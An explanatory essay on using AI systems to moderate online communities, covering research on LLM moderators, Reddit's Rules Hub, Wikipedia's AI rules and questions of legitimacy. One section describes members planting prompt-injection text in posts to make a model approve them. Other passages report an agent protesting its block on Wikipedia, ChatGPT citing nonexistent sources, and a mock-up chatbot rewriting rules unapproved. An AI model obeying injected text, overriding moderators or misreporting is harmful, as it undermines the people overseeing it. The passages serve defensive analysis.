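| Recommending | Which action it suggests to a moderator | A hurried moderator may accept it |
| Removing | Whether a post stays up | A legitimate post disappears until someone notices |
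| Writing or interpreting rules | What a rule says or covers | The same mistake affects every similar post |

An AI system meant only to recommend removing content can end up making the removal decisions, even if no one chose to give it that role. A moderator who accepts 200 suggestions in ten minutes has spent an average of three seconds on each and is hardly reviewing them.

Moderators can also easily delegate interpretation by accident. When they write a keyword filter, they choose the words themselves. If they instead give a language model the rule "no self-promotion", its output depends on what it classifies as self-promotion, even if they use that output only to sort the queue.

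### One rule, three kinds of software

A keyword bot checks each post against conditions that moderators have written. In an example from the documentation of Scored, a forum platform, a filter removes a post if its title contains "yoda" but not "lemons" and its author has a score below 350. The bot applies the filter the same way every time, so anyone who can read the filter can predict the result.

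Moderators or engineers train a classifier on thousands of old posts labelled "removed" or "kept", and it learns which features predict removal. It then scores each new post, and moderators choose the threshold above which the software acts.

An AI moderator receives the rule in ordinary language, together with the post and any context its software adds, such as a description of the community. It produces a judgement on whether the post breaks the rule, and often a reason. Nobody has to list banned words or label example posts, although examples can help.

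Imagine a woodworking subreddit that bans self-promotion but lets members share their own projects on Fridays. Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Intelligence Online*, describe a real subreddit with a similar exception. The woodworkers' subreddit receives three posts:

- A new member writes "20% off carved spoons at my shop" and adds a link.
- On a Friday, a member of five years' standing writes "I made a free calculator for estimating timber" and links to it.
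- A toolmaker pretends to be a customer and writes that a certain hand plane is the best he has ever owned. He includes no link, but all his earlier posts praise the same brand.

The keyword bot in the table removes posts containing "my shop" or "I made". The classifier's scores are invented, and its threshold is 0.8.

| Post | Keyword bot | Trained classifier | AI moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon shop | Removes it | Scores 0.96 and removes it | Removes it |
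| Free calculator | Removes it by mistake | Scores 0.70 and leaves it up | Should leave it up if the software supplies the Friday exception and the date |
| Fake customer | Leaves it up by mistake | Scores 0.15 and leaves it up by mistake | Probably leaves it up unless it also receives the account's history |

An honest customer could have written the same words as the fake one, so a better model wouldn't catch the fake from the post alone. Human moderators often look beyond the post. Abonizio and colleagues studied 13 communities on Reddit, Discord and other platforms and spoke to 26 moderators and 13 members. In one community about gender and identity, a member's long personal story included the phrase "I'm a real woman", which could have been an affirmation or a jab at trans women. A moderator checked the member's history, found that they were active in anti-trans communities, and removed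 both the comment and the member.

Trained classifiers may work more like keyword bots than they appear to. In *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025), Kim, Beniwal and colleagues built tables that score words and phrases by how strongly they are associated with removal. The tables performed about as well as neural networks trained for moderation. Moderators can read such a table and spot a phrase that shouldn't count, which is much harder with a neural network.

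*Challenges in Building Moderation Bots* (Bruns, 2025) describes a bot from the University of Passau that checks a conversation for nine features. Hate speech always triggers a response, while the other features count towards a threshold. A language model only writes the bot's reply, so people can examine the decision to intervene separately.

### What older automation taught

AutoModerator, Reddit's keyword bot, shows how much moderation simple rules can handle. For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation*, Jhaver, Birman and colleagues (2019) interviewed 16 moderators from five large subreddits. The moderators valued the bot because it removed obvious violations at any hour and spared them from reading some of the abuse. But it missed context, and they had to keep correcting its mistakes and updating its filters. Only some of them knew how to update the filters.

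Moderators also changed some rules to suit the bot. *Creating Group Rules with AI* (Nayak, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) notes that Reddit moderators required image captions so that AutoModerator would have text to check.

The logs in *The Gray Area* show mistakes that keyword filters make. One comment began "fellow europoor here" and joked about body fat, and AutoModerator removed it because "europoor" was on a list of racist terms. It removed another comment that contained "entrenched" because a filter meant to block discussion of transgender topics matched the letters "tren".

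Human moderators often had to correct the bots. About one in seven moderation actions belonged to a disputed case, in which at least two moderators, human or automated, made conflicting decisions. In 87% of disputed cases, a bot acted first and a person made the final decision, and in most of these the person approved something the bot had removed. The exact share is uncertain because another figure in the paper has bots involved in only about half of disputed cases. The subreddits had all chosen to publish their logs and were mostly political or controversial.

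Most of the bots' decisions stood, but some wrong ones may have stood because nobody checked them, and the logs don't show which. In political subreddits, for example, AutoModerator removed comments for containing "idiot", including one whose author was describing their own scrolling habits, and moderators rarely reversed these removals.

ClueBot NG is a Wikipedia bot that scores edits with a trained classifier and undoes those it rates as likely vandalism. It broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) found that bad edits stayed up for almost twice as long during these outages, though people and other tools eventually removed them. The bot's main contribution was therefore speed, which matters because readers see vandalism until it is undone.

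Fast enforcement can also drive away well-meaning newcomers. The number of active Wikipedia editors began falling in 2007, and in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013), Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues linked the fall to how the site treated these newcomers. Over the years, editors rejected more of their first contributions, increasingly using software, and newcomers whose work was rejected were less likely to stay. The study was observational, and Wikipedia's rules were also becoming harder for newer editors to change, so the decline can't be attributed to software alone. But a community that judges a bot only by how much vandalism it removes will overlook any newcomers the bot drives away.

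### The accuracy of AI moderators

*The Gray Area* also tested whether language models would make the same decisions as moderators. It drew 1,000 comments from each of the 24 subreddits. Half of the comments were disputed, and the moderators' final decisions were split equally between removal and approval. Six models received each comment with the subreddit's name, description and rules, and had to either remove or approve it. The study treated the last decision in the log as correct.

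It scored the models with macro-F1, which averages how well a model does on removals and on approvals. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5 when the two are equally common. The best model, Llama 70B, did as follows:

| Kind of case | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Only people acted, and nobody disagreed | 0.61 |
| A person and a bot disagreed | 0.59 |
| Human moderators disagreed | 0.51 |
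| A bot acted, and nobody disagreed | 0.51 |

When human moderators disagreed, the model's answers were, unsurprisingly, about as useful as random guesses. The low score in the last row might mean that the model failed, or that the bots had removed many acceptable comments and nobody restored them.

Even the 0.61 for undisputed human decisions is low, but the test may understate what a model can do. The models saw each comment without its thread, and moderators sometimes remove every comment in a thread regardless of content. A model might also have applied the written rules correctly where the moderators had not.

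Models recognise what kind of rule they are reading more reliably than these scores might suggest. In *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026), three people and three language models sorted subreddit rules into categories such as harassment and formatting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority of the human coders on 67% of rules. On a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with them was 0.62, compared with 0.65 among the coders themselves. Much of the difficulty in *The Gray Area* therefore probably comes from applying a rule to a case.

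Enforcing a community's rules also differs from recognising what it values. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested recognition of what communities value, using 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits. They counted a comment as valued if its votes put it in the top 5% for its subreddit, and compared it with comments in the bottom 70%. The score below is the chance of ranking a valued comment above one from the bottom 70%, so random guessing scores 0.5.

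| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Prefer whichever comment is less toxic | 0.45 |
| GPT-5-mini with a plain prompt | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, given the subreddit's description and the comment being answered | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small model trained on examples, given the same context | 0.71 |
| Best classifier, trained separately for each subreddit | 0.74 |

Politeness was a poor predictor of what members liked, and training on examples helped more than using a larger model. Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often rejected short, funny or mildly profane comments as low effort. It also missed inside jokes on gaming subreddits and overrated answers on expert forums such as r/AskHistorians that sounded authoritative but were wrong.

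With plain prompts, the language models missed more than 80% of the valued comments. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it asked whether a comment was in the top 5%. A model that took the figure literally would usually answer no, but half of the comments in the test were in the top 5%. Failing to rate a comment among the best is also very different from recommending its removal, so the result is stronger evidence against using such a model to choose featured posts than against using it to find insults.

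Training a classifier for each subreddit isn't always possible. Goyal and colleagues had up to 4,000 training comments per community, more than many small subreddits could label. The study's comments dated from 2016 and 2017, and votes depend partly on when someone posts. The models in both studies are also weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. A community should therefore test the model it plans to use on its own posts.

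### Languages, dialects and local customs

Moderation software can score well on average while treating one group of members much worse than others. Automated moderation had this problem before it used language models. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English as they were to label other tweets that way. The classifiers learned this bias from the people who labelled the training data. Kim and colleagues also cite concerns that classifiers with high scores may react to the mere mention of an ethnic group.

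Language models learn from far more varied text, but they still do worse outside English, according to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026). The Reddit tests described above compared communities, not dialects, so they can't show whether a model would treat Nigerian and American members alike.

Suppose 90% of a forum's legitimate posts are in standard English, where an AI moderator wrongly removes 1%, and 10% are in a dialect, where it wrongly removes 8%. Its overall error rate is only 1.7%, but a post in the dialect is eight times as likely to be wrongly removed as one in standard English, and nearly half of the mistakes fall on a tenth of the posts. Moderators can find this disparity only by measuring the error rate for each group separately.

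Results also vary between communities that share a language. In disputed cases in *The Gray Area*, Llama 70B had about a 46% chance of matching a moderator's decision in a subreddit where it did fairly badly and a 60% chance in one where it did fairly well. The classifiers that Goyal and colleagues trained did best on political subreddits and worst on science ones.

One reason is that written rules leave out local customs. In every community that Abonizio and colleagues studied, moderators relaxed the rules at certain times or in certain places. A Discord server about UFOs banned personal attacks and spam but had a "conflict-resolution" channel where members insulted each other for hours. Moderators there still removed racist slurs and bullying. An AI moderator applying only the published rules might have deleted everything in the channel, while one told to ignore the channel would have let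 the slurs through.

Moderators could write these customs down, but they may not be aware of all of them. Many told the researchers that they valued strict respect for rules, then enforced the rules flexibly. In one heated thread, a senior moderator removed a long-time member's comment, "snitches get stitches", without warning the member. The member clearly didn't intend to start violence, but the moderator had seen the phrase inflame arguments before.

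### Reddit's Rules Hub

On 5 August 2026, Reddit announced a wider release of Rules Hub, which uses language models to judge whether a post or comment breaks the intent of a subreddit's rule. Moderators still write the rules. For each one, they choose whether the software should enforce it and what should happen to a suspected violation:

- The software can send it to the moderators' queue for review.
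- The software can filter it, which on Reddit normally means hiding it until a moderator approves it.
- The software can remove it.

Letting an AI send posts to the queue delegates sorting and recommending, while letting it remove posts delegates the decision itself. All three options also delegate the interpretation of posts. Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, points out that AI could become the first to judge whether a post was a joke or an insult.

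Moderators can test a rule on older posts before enabling it, and can check logs to see why the software acted. The woodworking subreddit could run "no self-promotion" on its last 500 posts. If the software flagged 50 and moderators had originally removed 30 of them, they would have 20 disagreements to read, which would take 40 minutes at two minutes each. If most were Friday projects, they could add the exception to the rule and run the test again. They should also look at posts they had removed that the software missed.

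A test on old posts can't show how the software will handle something new, such as a form of advertising that nobody has tried in the community yet. It can also give the software a high score for repeating old mistakes. If AutoModerator had been wrongly removing posts for years, an AI moderator that removed the same kinds of posts would look accurate.

Reddit tested Rules Hub for several months with moderators from more than 700 communities. Those communities make up less than 1% of the site's total, and moderators who help test new tools may be more attentive than most. Newly created subreddits can now use the tool, and Reddit expects to extend it to others later in 2026. Press coverage of the launch includes no error rates from the trial.

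Reddit says Rules Hub isn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. According to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026), Rules Hub and two other tools will eventually take over AutoModerator's enforcement work, but only after Reddit tests them with moderators. AutoModerator's other functions will remain.

This restriction reduces the immediate benefit, because the largest communities have the most posts to review. New subreddits have few posts and few settled customs, so a mistake there affects fewer people. But they also have no old posts to test a rule on.

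Rules Hub could help newcomers by judging their posts instead of making them all wait. Many subreddits restrict accounts that are new or have little karma, and Social Media Today reports that Reddit wants communities to rely less on these thresholds as its tools improve. The same article warns that false positives may increase as people become less involved in the decisions. If those errors fall mainly on newcomers, Reddit could repeat Wikipedia's experience.

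Google's Jigsaw unit, which took part in the study by Abonizio and colleagues, was more cautious with a similar tool called Customizable Attributes. The tool scores how well each comment fits a community's guidelines, which are written in ordinary language. Early tests raised concerns about misuse, so Jigsaw gave the tool to professional trust-and-safety staff instead of volunteer moderators. Professionals may have more time to check the scores but are less likely than volunteers to know the community's customs.

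### The argument against rules as prompts

Neumann and colleagues discuss "policy-as-prompt" moderation, which means giving a general-purpose model a community's rules and asking it to apply them. They argue that this isn't enough to govern a community, for technical and social reasons.

An instruction influences a model but doesn't guarantee what it will do. Instructions from the model's developer also take priority over the moderators' prompt, as do any the platform has added. If the developer's instructions discourage profanity, a subreddit's rule that swearing is welcome may not fully override them. And if the developer replaces the model, the same rule can suddenly have a different effect.

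The social reason is that moderators do more than match posts to rules. When they disagree about a difficult post, they can discuss it and change the rule, and members can challenge their decisions. Neumann and colleagues argue that if software takes over these cases, moderators lose their expertise, members lose influence, and the rules gradually change to fit what the model can apply. AutoModerator's compulsory image captions were an early, mild example of rules changing in this way. Neumann and colleagues conclude that AI should only assist people's decisions or supplement their discussions, because a model can't take responsibility for what it does.

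Volunteer moderators already have little time for discussion or appeals. In *The Gray Area*, only about 594,000 of 3.7 million moderated comments, or 16%, had an understandable reason in the log, and bots made nearly half of the decisions. An AI moderator that gives a reason for each removal might offer members more than they get now, even if the reason is sometimes wrong.

The time that automated enforcement would save moderators depends on which cases it handles. Suppose a subreddit has 700 suspect posts a month and one in seven is disputed. If moderators spend 30 seconds on each of the 600 undisputed posts and ten minutes discussing each of the 100 disputed ones, the undisputed posts take five hours and the disputed ones nearly 17. Automating the undisputed posts would save less than a quarter of their time. But a team that currently spends five hours on undisputed posts and never discusses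 the disputed ones could use that time to discuss 30 of them for ten minutes each.

The reply works only if moderators spend the saved time this way and can tell in advance which posts are hard. Neumann and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis, which means testing how much a model's judgements change when the prompt changes. A community could have the model check each post against several wordings of the same rule and send the post to a person if the answers differ. This would catch some hard cases but miss those where the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

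The loss of expertise is a prediction. The paper argues for it but does not measure moderators' expertise before and after they adopt such a tool. The prediction is plausible because a new moderator who never sees routine cases has fewer chances to learn what the community accepts.

### Rules drafted with AI on WhatsApp

AI can also write the rules. Nayak and colleagues studied this with 20 people in India who ran WhatsApp groups, ranging from groups of family or friends to university groups with more than 100 members. In sessions of about an hour, each admin asked Meta AI, the chatbot built into WhatsApp, to suggest rules for their group and then told it what to change. The admins also looked at mock-up screens in which the chatbot scanned messages, reported possible problems and proposed rules to deal with them. On the last screen, it updated the rules by itself as conversations changed.

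Admins of large or formal groups found the drafts useful because they required little effort and covered problems the admins had overlooked. Admins of small groups of friends or relatives often thought written rules were unnecessary or even harmful to relationships. Both kinds of admin wanted to choose among the suggestions and adjust their tone. Many also wanted members to have a say, but a chatbot that consults only the admin doesn't give them one.

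Privacy was a particular concern. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that the company can't read them, and an admin who let AI scan a group would be sharing other people's messages as well as their own.

The study can't show whether AI-drafted rules improve behaviour, because nobody enforced them and the researchers interviewed only admins. Still, drafting is one of the safer tasks to delegate if a person has to approve the result. An admin can read ten proposed rules in a few minutes, whereas checking how software has applied them to 10,000 messages could take weeks. The last mock-up removes the approval step, since the chatbot could change a rule before anyone had read the new version.

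### Inspecting, reversing and switching off

To supervise an AI system, moderators need to see the exact text of each rule as the model receives it, including anything the platform adds, and a record of the model's other inputs. A log should show every action, the rule behind it and the model version used. It should also record who changes the rules. Subreddits already keep a page that records which moderator changed AutoModerator's settings, according to Nayak and colleagues.

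Calls for this kind of openness predate the current tools. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in 2020 that automated moderation should be highly transparent (York and McSherry, 2026, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*).

A model's stated reason for a judgement is useful but may not be what produced it. Moderators can test the reason by changing one detail of the post. If an AI moderator's stated reason for removing an advert is a link, but it still removes the advert without the link, the explanation was incomplete.

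Moderators should also review random samples of both the posts the software removed and the posts it left up. If 100 random removals contain no mistakes, the true error rate for removals is probably below 3%. Reviewing samples also keeps moderators in practice, which partly reduces the risk of lost expertise.

When moderators reverse a mistake, they also have to undo its consequences. Where repeated removals lead to a ban, as on r/changemyview, an author whose post is restored could still be banned unfairly if the removal stays on their record. Moderators also need a way to reverse decisions in bulk. If a new version of a model wrongly removed 400 posts over a weekend, restoring them one by one at 30 seconds each would take more than three hours.

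Moderators should be able to switch off each rule and each power separately. For example, they might stop the software from removing posts under a "no self-promotion" rule but still let it flag suspected adverts. Substack, a newsletter platform, lets publication owners turn off automatic hiding of replies and still show readers the rules. It normally exempts paid subscribers and accounts the owner follows from automatic hiding. This protects people the owner probably trusts, but the software may hide a stranger's reply when it would leave the same reply from a paid subscriber visible.

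A community can realistically switch off a system only if something else can take its place. When ClueBot NG failed, people and other tools could do its work on Wikipedia, though more slowly. Reddit moderators may have fewer alternatives in the future. The Next Web reports that Reddit is restricting outside access and that all trusted automation will eventually run on the company's own systems.

Some moderators would like a system they could switch on in an emergency. One moderator from an area prone to natural disasters told Abonizio and colleagues that overzealous AI would be acceptable during a hurricane, when the whole team might lose access to the community. The emergency settings should have an end date so that they don't stay on if everyone forgets about them.

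### Manipulation by members

Members learn to get around any moderator they can observe. They can misspell a forbidden word to defeat a keyword bot or write an advert in a style that a classifier hasn't seen. If the moderator is a language model, they can also add text to a post telling the model to approve it, which security researchers call prompt injection. Members may also report an opponent's harmless posts in large numbers, hoping the software will treat the reports as evidence.

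No single defence is reliable, so the most important precaution is to limit what a successful trick can achieve. Someone who tricks an AI moderator that can only judge one post at a time might get an advert approved, but could do far more damage if the moderator could also ban accounts and edit rules. The moderator's software should clearly mark members' text as material to judge, and a separate program should carry out only a short list of permitted actions. Moderators can look at a post after a sudden wave of reports without letting the number of reports decide the outcome.

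Neumann and colleagues note that some moderators may want to hide their prompts so that members can't easily get around them. But hidden prompts are harder for honest members to follow or challenge. A community can publish the rule and its exceptions while keeping private the details that mainly help people evade it, such as the score at which a spam filter acts.

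## Why members accept rules and decisions

Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among people subject to a rule or decision, that its maker had the right to make it. Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee this belief. Moderators depend on it because they can't watch everyone. Banned members, for example, have more reason to return under another name if they think the moderators had no right to ban them.

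Perceived legitimacy differs from legality. Reddit's terms may allow the company to dismiss a volunteer moderator, but the moderator's community can still see the dismissal as an abuse of power. It also differs from agreement with the outcome, since a member can think a removal was a mistake and still accept that the decision was the moderators' to make. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Bush v. Gore, the US Supreme Court ruling that settled the 2000 presidential election. Half the country disliked the result, yet compliance was swift and the court's standing didn't measurably suffer. Political scientists call this general goodwill toward an institution diffuse support, and they call approval of a particular decision specific support.

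People also use "legitimate" to make a moral claim that the rule-maker really has the right to decide. A survey can't settle whether that claim is true. Even if every member of a forum accepted its founder's rule that women can't join, a critic could still argue that nobody has the right to make such a rule.

### Procedural justice

Procedural justice is fairness in how someone reaches a decision, as distinct from whom the decision favours. The psychologist Tom Tyler, who has studied it mainly in courts and policing, found that it makes people more likely to see an authority as legitimate. It has four parts:

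- Voice means that people can give their side before the decision becomes final.
- Neutrality means that the decision-maker relies on facts and applies the same rules to everyone.
- Respect means that the decision-maker is polite and takes people's concerns seriously.
- Trustworthy motives means that people believe the decision-maker is trying to do what is right, and isn't settling a score.

A moderator can provide all four and still refuse to restore a post.

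Tyler, Katsaros and colleagues (2021), in *Social media governance*, tested this online by studying, with Facebook's permission, whether people whose posts the company had taken down broke the rules again. Both studies in the paper suggest that procedures users rate as just can reduce repeat violations. However, people who are already inclined to follow rules may also be more inclined to call a procedure fair. Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues, in *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, contrast procedural justice with the usual approach, in which platforms copy the law's reliance on punishment. If people follow a rule because they accept it, moderators don't have to catch them each time.

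### Reddit users whose posts moderators removed

Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed Reddit users about post removals within hours of each one. Their software collected recent posts from randomly chosen subreddits, waited at least three hours, and sent a survey to anyone whose post moderators had removed. About 8% of those contacted replied, and 907 people remained after the researchers discarded unusable answers. Most were men under 35, and 61% lived in the United States.

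Only 24% agreed that the removal was fair, while 60% disagreed. In their written comments, 37% said they didn't understand why it had happened. Reddit didn't automatically notify authors of removals, and 42% hadn't known about theirs until the survey invitation arrived.

The researchers then used regressions to find which factors went with a more favourable view. The standardised coefficients below measure the strength of each link after allowing for age, education, gender and history on Reddit. Zero means no link, and a negative number means that a higher value of the factor went with a less favourable view.

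| What the user reported | Link with calling the removal fair | Link with expecting to post there again |
|---|---|---|
| Received an explanation | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Suspected beforehand that the post might go | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Noticed the removal before the survey | 0.27 | Not significant |
| Found the rules clear | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Spent longer writing the post | −0.12 | −0.14 |
| Read the rules before posting | −0.31 | Not significant |

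The last row is surprising, because one might expect people who know a rule to accept its enforcement. But people who have read the rules have more reason to feel cheated when a post is removed. Some respondents complained that they had followed the rules carefully and lost the post anyway, or that the rules were too vague to follow.

These correlations don't show that explanations make people more accepting of removals. Moderators may be more likely to explain a removal when the violation is obvious, and users may be more likely to accept such a removal whether or not it is explained. The survey also measured whether people expected to post again, not whether they did.

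Of the 360 people who received an explanation, 20% thought a human moderator had written it, 51% thought a bot had, and the rest weren't sure. Their answers had no significant link with perceived fairness. This may not be good news for AI moderators, because human moderators often send ready-made text, so a person's explanation and a bot's may have looked much the same. The question was also about who had explained the removal, and users might care more about who had decided on it.

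### Contractors, algorithms, experts and juries

Pan and colleagues tested whether it matters to users who makes a moderation decision. They began with 58 real Facebook posts that some people might consider hateful, false or likely to incite violence, and used a preliminary survey to choose nine that divided opinion. They then showed 93 US Facebook users four decisions each, attributing each decision to a different decision-maker: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of Facebook users. Software chose at random whether Facebook had supposedly left the post up or taken it down. Participants learned only at the end that the decisions weren't real.

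Five questions measured perceived legitimacy, including whether the decision-maker was trustworthy and whether Facebook should keep using it. The combined score had a 20-point range. Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 higher than juries. The other differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

Agreement with the decision mattered more. Participants had rated on a five-point scale how closely the decision matched their own view, and each step up that scale raised the score by about 1.9 points, as much as replacing the algorithm with experts. Moving from the bottom of the scale to the top raised the score by 7.4 points. Part of this effect is built into the measure, because one of the five questions asked whether participants were satisfied with how the decision-maker had handled the post. But the researchers also analysed each question separately and found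 consistent results.

At the end, participants named the decision-makers they trusted most and least, and those they thought were most and least impartial. Some named more than one.

| Decision-maker | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
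| Jury of users | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

About half of the participants thought the algorithm was the most impartial, but a third trusted it least. In terms of procedural justice, it had neutrality but lacked another element. Many of those who distrusted it said that it couldn't understand people or that it performed badly. Even some of those who trusted it most added conditions, such as a check on its decisions or an appeal to a human.

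The experiment is a limited guide to volunteer communities. Pan and colleagues left out community moderation because its decisions depend on local norms. A jury of strangers from all of Facebook isn't much like a team of moderators whom members have known for years. The participants were also bystanders who had lost nothing, and they judged posts chosen to be divisive. Nearly everyone would agree with removing an obvious advert for fake watches, and in such a case the choice of decision-maker might matter more or not at all.

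The study also dates from before ChatGPT, when the typical algorithm was a classifier that gave no reasons. A newer model that performs better might address the complaint about poor understanding, but it wouldn't by itself satisfy people who wanted a human to check it.

In 2025, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales proposed using AI to give authors tailored feedback when reviewers rejected their drafts. According to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Reject Founder's AI Review Proposal* (2025), editors turned this down after ChatGPT failed a basic test of Wikipedia's policies. Its advice had included citing sources that don't exist. Editors objected to the quality of the feedback even though the model would only have explained decisions that people had made. In June 2026, according to InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026), Wales said that agents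 could usefully alert editors to news they might miss, but that Wikipedia wouldn't let AI edit directly because nobody can really trust it.

### The 2023 Reddit protest

In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge for its API, which outside software uses to read and write posts. Access had been free. Volunteers relied on it for moderation tools and for phone apps that many preferred to Reddit's own, and AI companies had used it to collect training text. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, argued that the company shouldn't give such valuable data to some of the world's largest companies for nothing. The developer of Apollo, a popular app, estimated that the new prices would cost him $20 million a year, and he shut it down.

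On 12 June, moderators closed thousands of subreddits to the public or stopped new posts, and most planned to reopen after 48 hours. Reddit exempted non-commercial accessibility apps and promised that moderation tools would keep free access, but it didn't withdraw the prices. It warned moderators who kept their subreddits closed that it could replace them, and most subreddits reopened.

Few protesters disputed Reddit's legal right to charge for access to its servers. They objected that it had used that right with little notice and little regard for the people who did the site's unpaid work. In Tyler's terms, their complaint was mostly about voice and respect.

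Huffman also questioned the moderators' own authority. In an interview with NBC News, he compared them to "landed gentry" and suggested letting members vote them out. He had an obvious interest in weakening the protest, but his criticism had some merit, because a moderator who closes a subreddit shuts out every member, including those who don't care about the API. Some teams asked their members to vote before continuing the protest, which gave those teams a better claim to speak for the community than teams that decided alone.

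Moderators complied when they reopened their subreddits, but this does not show that they accepted Reddit's decision. Many had spent years building their communities and would have lost control of them by keeping them closed. In 2024 Reddit began requiring moderators to get the company's approval before making a public subreddit private, which made another shutdown harder but did not resolve the dispute.

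### Wikipedia's decision of March 2026

On English Wikipedia, the volunteers made the rule themselves. A guideline that they adopted on 24 November 2025, which Willison (2025) quotes, covered only the use of language models to write new articles "from scratch". On 20 March 2026 they replaced it with a broader one that prohibits using these models to generate or rewrite the text of any article. Quartz describes two exceptions:

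- Editors may use AI for basic copy-editing of their own writing, as long as it adds no new content. A person has to review its suggestions first.
- Editors may use AI to help translate an article from another language's Wikipedia into English if they know the original language well enough to check the translation.

Maiberg reported the margin in 404 Media as 40 to 2, and Quartz repeated that figure, but others have reported 44 to 2. Either way, between 95% and 96% were in favour. The exact count matters less than it would in an election, because whoever closes such a discussion on Wikipedia is supposed to weigh the arguments as well as the numbers.

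Earlier proposals for a Wikipedia rule on AI-generated content failed because people agreed that a rule was needed but found each draft too vague or too rigid, according to Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who wrote the successful proposal (Tech Newsday, *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use*, 2026). *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026) quotes Lebleu as saying that "cautious optimism" among the holdouts was turning to "genuine worry". Agents were part of the reason. In *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026), Lebleu describes the scale of disruption possible when an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day". One veteran editor told Adair that the new rule still wasn't strict enough.

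The process gave editors a voice, since any of them could comment and the proposer had taken account of objections to earlier drafts. The rule also rests on policies that editors had long accepted, such as the requirement that readers can check every claim against a source. But fewer than 50 people took a side, while tens of thousands edit the site in a typical month, and those who follow policy discussions are unlikely to be typical editors. A newcomer who pastes in a chatbot's paragraph has probably never heard of the discussion, and whether they see the rule as legitimate may depend on how politely someone explains the removal.

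### Do the agents have to accept the rule?

When Wikipedia blocked TomWikiAssist, the agent complained of mistreatment. A community might answer that a rule on agents is legitimate if its human members accept it, whatever the agents say. The argument has three premises:

1. A rule is legitimate if the people subject to it accept its maker's right to make it.
2. The people subject to a rule on agents are the community's human members, and nothing an agent writes counts as accepting or rejecting the rule.
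3. The human members do accept it.

The first premise is true by definition if it is about perceived legitimacy, but it is false as a moral claim. In the forum that excludes women, the members who accept the rule aren't the ones who suffer from it.

There is a good argument for the second premise. An agent's complaint may reflect its operator's instructions, as TomWikiAssist's may have done. If agents' objections counted like members' objections, someone running 88 agents would have 88 voices while everyone else had one. Whether some AI systems might have interests of their own is a separate question, and a complaint that an operator could have ordered is poor evidence that they do.

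Moderators can still consider what an agent writes. If it points out that one rule contradicts another, the contradiction exists no matter who noticed it. The community can assess the argument without giving the agent a vote.

The premise also leaves out people who aren't members. Operators are subject to the rule even if they never post themselves. The rule may also affect other communities. Hwang, Rollins and colleagues (2025), in *Governing Together*, ran workshops with 24 people involved in the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers. They use the term "governance frictions" for cases where one community's decision undermines another's goals. If a large subreddit bans agents and their operators send them to a small one on the same subject, the small subreddit's volunteers take on a burden that the large one's members never had to consider.

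The third premise is factual, and moderators often have to guess whether it is true. Silence can mean acceptance, ignorance or resignation. People who strongly object may already have left, which makes the remaining members look more united.

A member who relies on an agent because of a disability is a hard case. An autistic respondent to Jhaver and colleagues' survey had a post removed from r/disability. She wrote that "it takes significant effort for me to write up things" in a way that others will receive well, and that she felt sad the effort had been for nothing. She didn't mention using AI, but suppose a member like her now gives her notes to an agent, which writes and publishes her posts and replies. Suppose also that the subreddit then bans all agents, with 95% of members in favour.

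The second premise fails here because a human member takes part through the agent's posts. Ignoring "whatever the agents say" would mean ignoring her objection to the rule if she used the agent to write it. The third premise is also weaker than the 95% figure makes it seem, because the ban may end her membership while most members lose nothing.

Wikipedia's exception for copy-editing would help her only partly, because she could have AI tidy sentences she had written but not turn her notes into new ones. That may be reasonable for an encyclopedia, since its articles have to be correct whoever wrote them. A support forum has much less reason to care who wrote the sentences, as long as the experience they describe is real.

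Moderators could exempt disabled members, but they would have to ask for proof, which is intrusive, or take everyone's word for it, which spammers would exploit. A better exception would depend on conduct. Anyone could use an agent if a person approves each post before publication, the profile discloses the arrangement, and the account stays below a modest daily posting limit. The member in the example could comply without revealing her diagnosis. Moderators couldn't verify that she approves each post, but the limit would cap the harm if somebody lied.

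With these changes, the argument supports the narrower conclusion that a community can regard its rule as accepted without asking the agents, as long as it has asked the people who depend on those agents. Even then, acceptance doesn't show that the rule is just.

### Can an AI moderator borrow its volunteers' authority?

The other argument is that members will accept an AI moderator's decisions because they accept the volunteer moderators' right to moderate. The volunteers choose the rules that the AI enforces, and accepting someone's authority includes accepting the tools they use.

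Members plausibly feel goodwill toward moderators in communities such as Robert Peck's, where they know the moderators and can see their work. That goodwill can't be assumed everywhere, since most people in Jhaver and colleagues' survey thought the removal of their post was unfair. If members don't feel goodwill toward the volunteer moderators, none can carry over to an AI moderator.

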